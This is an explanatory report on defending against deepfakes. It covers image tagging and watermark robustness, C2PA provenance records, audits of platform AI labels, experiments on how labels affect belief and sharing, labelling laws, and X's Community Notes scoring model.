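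Innocent copies are probably the biggest problem. Haldane's sister might upload the school-fair picture to congratulate her, or a local newspaper might use it. The tag is designed to survive manipulation, so finding it does not show that anyone altered the photo. If people uploaded 10,000 pictures a day with somebody else's tag and 20 were harmful deepfakes, 99.8% of the alarms would be false. The platform could recognise plain copies by comparing perceptual hashes of the upload and Haldane's own photos, but harmless crops and collages would still look altered.

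### Other platforms and newer generators

A second platform can't use the tag unless the first one shares its decoder and some way to look up the IDs. It may even destroy the tag by adding its own. *Uncovering and Mitigating Destructive Multi-Embedding Attacks in Deepfake Proactive Forensics* (Jia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six tagging methods, not including FakeTagger, by tagging each picture twice with the same encoder but a different message. The average share of wrong bits in the first tag rose from 0.5% to 38%, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder apparently treats the old tag as noise and writes over it. One method that ties its tag to the shape of the face was much more resistant, and training the other methods with a simulated second tag also helped.

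A forger with access to an encoder could overwrite a tag. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could add noise to disrupt the hidden message, although noise strong enough to destroy it might be visible.

Newer generators can remove a tag even when no one intends to. FakeTagger's tests used face-manipulation programs that predate the spread of diffusion models. A diffusion editor adds a lot of noise to a photo and then rebuilds it, which can wash out a faint signal, as *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) explains. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) found that three leading methods of hiding messages in images became much less accurate after such editing.

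### Successors to FakeTagger

In *All in One*, Wu, Wang and Guo (2026) try to distinguish manipulated faces from ones that have only been blurred, resized or compressed. Their tag, LIDMark, contains a 16-bit identifier and the positions of 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software compares the positions stored in the tag with those in the circulating picture and classifies the face as fake if they differ by more than 3.24 pixels on average. This check separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94.

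An unaltered copy posted by Haldane's sister would probably pass, but so would the bribery picture if the generator changed Haldane's surroundings but not her face.

The identifier also survived a face-swapping program that the researchers had not used in training, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. After StarGAN-v2, which alters the whole image, 8.5% of bits were wrong in images of 256 × 256 pixels. If the errors were independent, all 16 bits would be right only about a quarter of the time. Sixteen bits also allow only 65,536 identifiers, far too few for a large platform.

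In these face-swap tests, the tagged photo supplied the pose and background, and another picture supplied the new face. A forger who puts Haldane's face on somebody else's body takes only her likeness from the tagged photo. The good face-swap results are therefore weak evidence about this kind of fake, which is common among intimate deepfakes.

Other successors change who or what the tag identifies. *SAiW* (2026) describes a watermark whose decoder identifies the source directly, and *Whether, Which, and Whose* (2026) deals with photos of several people.

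In *Doctor Trigger*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a system that does not depend on the platform. A publisher, such as a newsroom or Haldane's council, adds a weak signal to each face before releasing a photo and keeps a private record. Anyone who doubts a circulating copy can submit it, and the publisher's software checks whether the face matches the record and whether the signal is still there. If either check fails, the copy counts as "unconfirmed" and a person can look into it.

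In tests on three face datasets, comparing copies with the record distinguished face swaps and AI-made alterations from genuine copies. However, the check requires knowing which released photo to compare and what processing the copy has gone through. It also runs only on request, so it would not stop the resident's upload on Tuesday evening.

### Altering photos so that generators fail

Protective alteration is meant to stop the fake from being made. Software alters a photo with a pattern that people barely notice but that causes errors in a generator's neural network. If it works, the fake that the resident generates has a distorted face. Haldane would add the pattern at stage 1, and it would take effect at stage 3, even if the resident used a program on his own computer.

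Wang and colleagues note that these methods usually require some knowledge of the generator, which a victim rarely has. Software can also detect the patterns, and ordinary processing can destroy them. Wu and colleagues report that some later researchers have designed patterns to withstand compression by social networks, but warn that the patterns may also interfere with legitimate editing. Haldane also can't add a pattern to copies that other people have already saved.

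### Watermarks from AI tools

If AI companies mark what their tools produce, nobody has to tag the victim's photos. Google's SynthID watermarks text, images and audio, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists the image watermark's robustness as above 99% under common edits.

Some methods add the watermark before the picture exists. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the tool can arrange that noise in a secret pattern. A detector later estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and looks for the pattern. One such method, Gaussian Shading, compares 256 bits with a secret message, and an unmarked picture should match about 128 of them by chance. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) accepted a picture as marked in its tests if at least 147 bits matched, which happens by chance about once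 in 100 times.

That would be far too many false alarms for a platform. But if the bits behave like coin tosses, requiring about 167 matching bits would cut the rate to roughly one in a million. Being able to set the rate this way is a major advantage over classifiers, whose false-alarm rates depend on what people upload.

Lee and Cho tested eight watermarks of this general kind with five AI editors, which replaced objects or backgrounds or changed the style. At the main settings, detectors still found seven of the watermarks in at least 98.6% of the edited pictures, but found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in 63% to 80%. After the researchers compressed, blurred or otherwise distorted the edited pictures, detection of Tree-Ring fell to between 36% and 47% on average, while detection of four of the others stayed above 99%. After five successive edits with one editor, detectors found Tree-Ring only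 6% of the time.

These results are much better than those in *Vanishing Watermarks*, perhaps because a pattern in the starting noise affects the whole picture. The two studies used different watermarks and edits, so they do not show how well a commercial system such as SynthID would perform.

A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited a file. It does not show that the file misleads anyone, since a harmless birthday card gets the same mark as the bribery picture. A missing watermark proves very little, because the forger may have used a tool that adds none.

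Outsiders also need a detector. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. In a smaller test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, the chatbot Gemini recognised its own images in all five trials after the testers had removed a watermark, presumably the visible one.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding a hidden record of the user's identity in each generated picture. A picture could then be traced to the user who generated it, whereas FakeTagger's mark leads to the victim. Everyone's harmless pictures would become traceable too. A company may lose customers even if its watermark doesn't identify users. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

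### C2PA provenance records

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record, also known as a Content Credential, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Some cameras also add these records, starting with a Leica model in October 2023.

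An AI tool creates a record roughly as follows:

1. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture.
2. It writes the hash into the record, together with statements such as "created using generative AI".
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.

Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash. If the picture or the statements have changed since signing, the check fails. The signature therefore protects the record against forgery, but it can't prevent someone from deleting the record.

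*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that a valid record shows a file's history, not whether its content is true. If the resident posted a real photo of Haldane with a false caption about a bribe, the camera's record would still be valid. A record might expose other miscaptioned media, for instance by showing that supposed footage of today's flood is three years old.

A missing record does not show that a picture is fake. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter people from deleting records only by treating any file without one as suspicious. Genuine photos would then need records too, including photos taken on old phones or by witnesses who have good reasons to hide where they were.

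### How marks get lost

People often delete provenance records without meaning to. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's generator Sora kept its record if the user pressed the download button, but lost it if the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". A screenshot is a new file, so it does not contain the record. Platforms also remove records when they process uploads.

| What happens to the file | Provenance record | Hidden watermark |
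|---|---|---|
| Someone saves it through the browser | May disappear | Stays if the pixels are unchanged |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Disappears | May survive, depending on the method |
| A platform processes the upload | Usually disappears | Often survives |
| Another AI tool edits it | May disappear | Depends on the method and the edit |

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded marked files to four platforms and then downloaded them where possible. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors could read. When TikTok labelled a post as AI-generated, it also wrote that information into the file, so another platform could read it after a re-upload. The other platforms mostly did not do this.

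A watermark that survives helps only if the next platform checks for it. TikTok and YouTube list C2PA records among the sources for their automatic labels, but they don't mention other companies' hidden watermarks. Instagram refers more vaguely to "industry-standard AI signals", and X names no method.

### Audits of the platforms

Four tests since October 2025 have checked whether platforms tell users that a file is AI-made. The first two took place that month. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open.

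Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta often missed material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

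Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the newest test on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them from new accounts, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One disclosure |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% labelled |
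| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% labelled: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The figures suggest progress, especially on Instagram, but the audits used different tools and platforms. The September test was also small. YouTube's 63%, for example, represents five of eight videos.

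Many failures seem to have mundane causes. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, examined the March results. Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. Instagram apparently read the ordinary field but not C2PA records, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could process only OpenAI's simpler C2PA records, not Google's. IPTC recommends that generators record AI use in both places.

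Similar gaps remained in September. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini, but only one of seven uploads from the video and image generator Kling received a label. TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, even though both had C2PA records. It had announced in July that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). Instagram and YouTube also labelled some files from Luma, in which the researchers had found only a visible mark. They may therefore have used a classifier or some other clue.

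### From marked files to deepfakes in the feed

The audits used newly made files that nobody had cropped or passed around. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They examined 400 posts by hand and judged 43 to be deepfakes in the broad sense. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had an AI label from the platform or the creator. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 48%. It may also be lower than 33% because the researchers left out posts they could not confidently identify as fake.

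Three things have to go right before a mark from an AI tool can produce a label:

coverage = share of fakes with a mark × share of marks that survive until upload × share the platform then recognises

Suppose that 70% of harmful fakes come from tools that add marks, and that half of these still have a readable mark when someone posts them. Both figures are invented. If the platform recognises 61% of the surviving marks, as in the September test, it labels about 21% of the harmful fakes. Even if it recognised every surviving mark, it would label only 35%.

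The EU's AI Act may increase the share of fakes that carry marks. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that offer generators to add machine-readable marks, with four more months for tools already on the market. The September test therefore took place before the older tools had to comply. The rule will have less effect on people who run open models on their own computers and switch the marking off, or who post a screenshot.

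## Labels on AI-generated posts

Labeling a post is the mildest action a platform can take once it knows the post contains AI-made media. In experiments, people who see a label usually understand that AI made the picture, and they are often slightly less likely to believe the accompanying claim. Labels have less effect on sharing. They can also reduce belief in true claims and change how people judge unlabeled posts.

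### Types of label

The mildest labels are small tags such as Meta's "AI Info". Some appear only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. When Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts in August 2026, 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible, compared with all of those on TikTok and X. More prominent labels warn viewers that the post may mislead them. The strongest is a screen that covers the picture until the viewer chooses to see it.

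Platforms label posts as AI-generated because the creator disclosed the use of AI, software found a mark or other sign of AI, or an employee reviewed the post. Creators applied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content. Instagram requires this for video and audio but not for still images, and X offers a label but does not require it. People who want to deceive have little reason to disclose their use of AI. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels added by this system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

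Meta uses three labels, which the Oversight Board has described in its decisions:

| Label | When it applies | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | The file contains a standard AI mark, or the user discloses AI | Software |
| High Risk | Someone has digitally created or altered the media, and it is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI was used | Meta's policy staff |

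When the Board ruled on the fake Haifa video, Meta could add AI Info automatically only to still images. The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues showed that Instagram was also labelling some videos automatically by September 2026.

Neither high-risk label moves a post down the feed. Users who try to share a labeled post may see a pop-up first, which could discourage some of them. Users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use can lose reach or some account features for a time, but only if Meta's staff take up the case.

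Software can add the AI Info label as soon as somebody uploads a file, but a high-risk label can't be added until the post reaches the policy staff. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), those staff did not examine the Haifa video until the Oversight Board selected the case on 18 November 2025, when the video was five months old.

### The Oversight Board's criticism of Meta

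In the Haifa decision, the Board called Meta's ways of labelling AI video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for a conflict. Meta relied too heavily on users to disclose their own fakes and on staff reviews that seldom took place. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* lists its recommendations, which include:

- writing separate rules for AI-generated content;
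- using the high-risk labels much more often, with clearer ways for software and ordinary reviewers to pass cases to the policy staff;
- adding provenance records and hidden watermarks to everything that Meta's own AI tools make, and showing users the provenance information wherever it exists;
- investing in better detection, including for audio and video;
- publishing the penalties for failing to disclose AI.

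Some members also wanted Meta to downrank posts with a high-risk label or stop recommending them.

A later case closely resembles Ruth Haldane's. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor reported it, but no Meta employee reviewed her report. When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video could stay up without an AI label. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published on 17 September 2026, ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees.

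Most members thought the video would otherwise have needed a High Risk AI label. A few would have accepted an AI Info label, while others favoured removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. The majority asked Meta to use high-risk labels in more situations, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content and impose heavier penalties on people who repeatedly share it. The video and the album that contained it had just over 5,000 views, so a system that reviewed only viral posts would probably have missed them.

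Meta had promised in advance to carry out the Haifa ruling, and the news site DIGIT reported that it promised labelling after the decision. Labelling could do little about the original post, which had already disappeared along with its page. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta can reject its policy recommendations, as WITNESS's *Meta Oversight Board decision on AI generated conflict video* points out.

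### Knowing, believing and sharing

A label on the picture of Haldane taking a bribe could lead her neighbours to realise that AI made it, stop believing that she took a bribe, or decide not to share the post. One effect does not guarantee the others. A neighbour might accept that the picture is artificial but still think it illustrates a real scandal, and another might share it as a joke.

Labels are best at showing that AI was involved. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images. The labels made participants believe that people had played a smaller part in creating the images, even when this was false. They did not change how truthful the images seemed or whether participants said they would engage with them.

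Other experiments did find an effect on belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one post each. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw it without a label and others saw it with one of several labels. The researchers measured the difference in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary:

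effect = (average with label − average without label) ÷ standard deviation

In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the claim by 0.14 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 SD and "False" by 0.23 SD. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD, equivalent to a move to about the 37th percentile.

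It is unclear whether stronger wording works better. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked them to rate whether the events shown had really happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered the ratings by 0.27 SD and "Misleading" by 0.28. However, the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the labels differed less than their headings suggest.

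Results for text are mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as paying student athletes. Almost everyone who saw a label saying who wrote the message believed the label, but it did not make the arguments less persuasive or change how accurate they seemed. This may be because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a picture is poor evidence if AI made it.

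Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the labels made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole article without human help.

The evidence on sharing is weaker still. In Wittenberg's two experiments, the "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 SD, and neither change was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI did reduce willingness to share. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made people less willing to share headlines. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect for political news posts in two experiments with 11,044 participants.

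Geissler and colleagues found that people also share some fakes they recognise, which would fit a weak effect of labels on sharing. All these experiments asked people what they would do, usually while looking at a single post. Even then, some of Wittenberg's participants said they had missed the label at first.

### Deepfakes that persuade despite a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a stronger notice, which participants read before watching a video. An actor played a local official who appeared to admit taking a bribe in a secret recording. The researchers made a deepfake version by swapping in another actor's face, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Afterwards, participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely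 guilty).

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | −0.29 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | Deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Real | None | 2.18 |
| Real | Deepfakes exist | 1.49 |
| Real | This video is a deepfake | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control. The specific warning lowered it by 1.52:

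1.52 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 0.63

The warning reduced the video's influence by nearly two-thirds, but the video still influenced people who believed the warning.

The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and the official was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of a story and assumed the man in it was guilty. Deepfakes may harm real politicians in a similar way, though. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even though most viewers recognized them as fake.

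### True claims with AI pictures

An AI label describes how an image or video was made, but viewers may read it as a judgment on whether the post's claim is true. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison. The attack had really happened, but forensic analysts later concluded that the video was probably AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board. A correct AI label could therefore have led viewers to believe, wrongly, that there had been no attack. The opposite problem occurs when someone posts a real photo with a false caption, because the post gets no AI label.

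Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts, six for each combination of real or AI-generated image and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

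| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | People believed it less often | People rejected it more often |
| Real photo | No clear change | People rejected it less often |

The benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% of the time with one. To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

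d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who believes false claims as often as true ones scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning towards either answer would get about 59% of the posts right without labels and 58% with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but there is no sign that labels made people check claims more carefully. Participants seem to have used the labels as a shortcut instead.

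The researchers found too few real examples of AI images with true captions, so they wrote some of the captions themselves. But *The Unintended Consequences* also found that labels lowered belief in true claims. In a study of science posts reported by The Debrief, AI labels sometimes made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that an AI label describes only where a picture came from, but they did not test whether this explanation would help.

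### Effects on unlabelled posts

If a platform labels only some fakes, users may assume that everything without a label is genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it by labelling only three of the six AI images shown to each participant in the label groups.

In one experiment, a label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). Seeing labels on other posts raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photos but only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant. More trust in genuine photos is a good result, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that labels make people more likely to trust the fakes that a platform misses.

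These figures also allow a rough estimate of the net effect on AI images:

net change = coverage × (−0.09) + (1 − coverage) × 0.011

Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes about topics such as war and politics. At that rate, the average AI image would lose about 0.022 points. Labels would still do more good than harm, but only about a quarter as much good as if the platform labelled every fake. This calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled images is the same whatever share of fakes is labelled, which nobody has established.

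Real photos with false captions may be the bigger danger. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe these captions. Miscaptioned images outnumbered AI images by more than three to one in CONVEX, the collection of X posts with users' notes. A small increase in belief in miscaptioned photos could therefore cancel out much of the benefit of labeling AI fakes.

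### Doubt about real footage

The liar's dividend is the advantage that dishonest people gain when public awareness of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. If the resident had filmed Haldane taking a real envelope of banknotes, Haldane could have claimed that the video was AI-generated. The false denials that the Oversight Board observed during the crises in Iran and Venezuela were attempts to exploit doubt about what is real.

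Warnings about deepfakes can increase doubt about genuine videos. In the experiment with the bribe video, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. The reminder was almost as effective against the deepfake as the specific warning. A false warning that the real video was a deepfake lowered its rating to 1.29. In a later experiment about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, a false warning on the real video had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

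In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants read that at least one of five videos was fake, then watched four real videos and one deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out just the deepfake, and nearly half suspected more than one video.

Labels on individual posts seem to cause less doubt about genuine content than general warnings do. Labels on AI images did not clearly make people more suspicious of genuine, unlabelled photos in either Pawelczyk's experiment or the one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. This is a reason to label particular fakes where possible and to be careful with general warnings. But none of these experiments included a politician who denied a genuine video, so they do not show how much a liar can gain from the doubt.

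Wrong labels can also undermine trust in labels. Meta renamed its "Made with AI" tag "AI Info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their images. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67.3% of participants who had seen only correct labels thought that some AI images had been left unlabelled, and nearly half thought that some real photos had been labelled. The questions were leading, but the answers suggest that even a perfect system would face suspicion. Still, three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

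### Labels in real feeds

Experiments with invented feeds cannot show how labels affect actual views and shares. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that found lower engagement with AI-labelled content. If labels do reduce engagement, creators have another reason not to disclose their use of AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research on Twitter, which found that warning labels had no overall effect on engagement, although well-explained warnings could reduce it. Twitter's labels warned of misinformation, so neutral AI labels may work differently.

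Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts can give a misleading estimate of how labels affect sharing. Creators who disclose AI may post different material from those who hide it, and a platform may find AI marks more easily in some kinds of file. A platform could measure the effect more clearly by leaving the label off a random sample of qualifying posts and comparing their shares with those of the rest.

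Until somebody publishes such a test, survey results can give a rough idea of the effect on belief. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the share of people who believed a false claim with an AI image fell from 17.9% without a label to 15.1% with one, a reduction of about 16%. Suppose that a platform labels 33% of such posts immediately, so that no views come before the label:

0.33 × 1 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05

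The labels would then prevent about 5% of the false beliefs. The true figure could be lower, because some labels are hidden in descriptions and people scrolling through a feed may miss the others. Stronger wording on the labels might raise the figure.

A late label would prevent even less. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views, counting only those with available view counts.

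### Labelling laws

The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied in full since 2 December 2026, when the extra time for older AI tools to add machine-readable marks ended. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

The Digital Services Act does not prescribe what platforms' labels should look like or how platforms should find deepfakes. Election guidelines from 2024 recommend that labels stay in place when users reshare a post. The EU has designed standard icons for AI content, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that regulators recommend them to platforms.

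China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata for all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They also penalise removing labels and labelling human-made content as AI-generated. In the EU, the duty to label images, audio and video visibly applies only to deepfakes. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, includes provisions on clear and conspicuous disclosure.

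The 33% labelling rate is the closest thing to a measure of compliance in Europe. Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked for visible notices inside the pictures and videos, such as a watermark or a line of text. They found one in 31 of 141 posts with AI-generated or computer-rendered content, and in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

These figures do not show how many people or companies broke the law. The AI Act exempts private individuals, many of the posts were older than the new duties, and the Digital Services Act lets platforms choose other ways to reduce risks.

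Official data so far give little indication of how many deepfakes carry a label. Platforms have to report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but the database has no label filter for the four platforms in the audit. Only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown for synthetic media, and 99.97% of those concern posts that Instagram removed or downranked. Outside researchers therefore still have to collect posts and check them by hand to estimate the number.

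## Notes by users and fact-checkers

A label only marks a picture as AI-made, while a note by users or fact-checkers can also explain what is wrong with the claim. Under the fake picture of Ruth Haldane taking a bribe, a note could link to the original school-fair photo. Notes can also correct false captions on genuine photos, which AI labels cannot. On X, people repost a misleading post much less once a note appears under it. However, most proposed notes never appear, and those that do usually come after most of the spread has happened.

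### How a note reaches the public

X started its notes programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and now calls it Community Notes. Contributors need an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they have to rate other people's notes before they can write their own. They can then write short notes explaining why a post is misleading. At first, only other contributors see a note, and they rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then uses an algorithm to decide whether the support is broad enough to show the note to everyone.

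Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own staff, that contributors during the pilot came across most of the posts they annotated while using the app normally. Posts with more views were more likely to get a note. Haldane's picture, seen mainly by people in one town, might never get one.

### The scoring model

X's program tries to predict how each contributor will rate each note:

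predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean reflects how generous contributors are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this particular rater is. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the program calculates from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, the predicted rating rises. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and whether the note appears depends only on this term.

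The program looks for the numbers that minimise this total over all ratings:

(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (mean² + rater term² + note term²) + 0.03 × (rater viewpoint² + note viewpoint²)

The program penalizes a large note term five times as heavily as an equally large viewpoint term, so it attributes support for a note to shared viewpoints wherever it can. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its term was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful if its term was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

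Suppose someone posts the bribery picture on X, three contributors each propose a note, and each note gets six ratings. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the overall mean is 0.5, every rater term is 0 and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| Ratings | Note viewpoint | Note term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters from each side, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.43 | Appears |
| Three "helpful" from the +1 side, three "not helpful" from the −1 side | 0.49 | 0 | Stays hidden |
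| Six "helpful" from the +1 side, none from the other | 0.41 | 0.08 | Stays hidden |

No rater objected to the third note. It could be excellent or could merely suit its raters' politics, and the formula attributes most of its support to politics. An earlier version of Birdwatch accepted any note with at least 84% "helpful" ratings, so it would have shown this one.

The program then drops contributors who wrote poor notes or whose early ratings often differed from the provisional results, and recalculates everything. In the pilot, this removed about half of the raters.

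The model also hides accurate notes if one side refuses to support them. Wojcik and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to show good notes on contentious topics.

According to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a study that AFP covered in October 2026 found that X's Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections, including some that Elon Musk had promoted.

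Organised groups can also try to get a note's "helpful" status removed. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained this status about three hours after the post. The operator of a Telegram channel with over 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day it had lost the status. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the loss, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals on that channel and another.

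### Notes on AI-generated media

CONVEX, the collection of X posts with users' notes, shows how contributors deal with different kinds of fakes. In the table, a "verdict" means raters agreed on whether a note was helpful.

| | Median time to first note | Noted posts with a verdict | Notes needed for a verdict | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 1.26 | 81.4% |
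| Edited videos | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 1.40 | 71.2% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 1.41 | 71.1% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 1.41 | 69.4% |
| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 1.42 | 70.5% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 1.47 | 66.8% |

Contributors take longer to write the first note on an AI video, but raters then agree after fewer notes. Chrysidis and colleagues did not report how many hours this takes, so agreement may not come sooner. For images, the difference in the number of notes almost disappears.

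The last column presumably counts only notes with a verdict, since otherwise far more than 36.2% of the AI videos would have one. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly 29% of noted AI videos and 21% of noted miscaptioned videos end up with a public note. Both figures would be lower if they included fakes that nobody annotated.

One reason for the delay may be that AI posts draw relatively few replies, since an argument in the replies can alert contributors. Another may be that a newly generated scene has no original for somebody to recognise, unlike an old photo with a new caption.

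Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more readily on AI videos because many contain visible errors and because contributors cite AI tools as evidence. Whether AI made a clip is also a narrower question than whether a caption is misleading. But some of this evidence is weak. Contributors mentioned Grok more than any other AI system, often by linking to its replies, yet it did poorly when the same researchers tested it as a detector.

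### Notes and the lifespan of a post

An ordinary post has already had most of its views by the time a note arrives. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets. Half of the tweets got half of their first-day views within 79.5 minutes. Fewer than 4% took more than eleven hours to reach that point, which is roughly how long a typical AI video takes to get its first proposed note.

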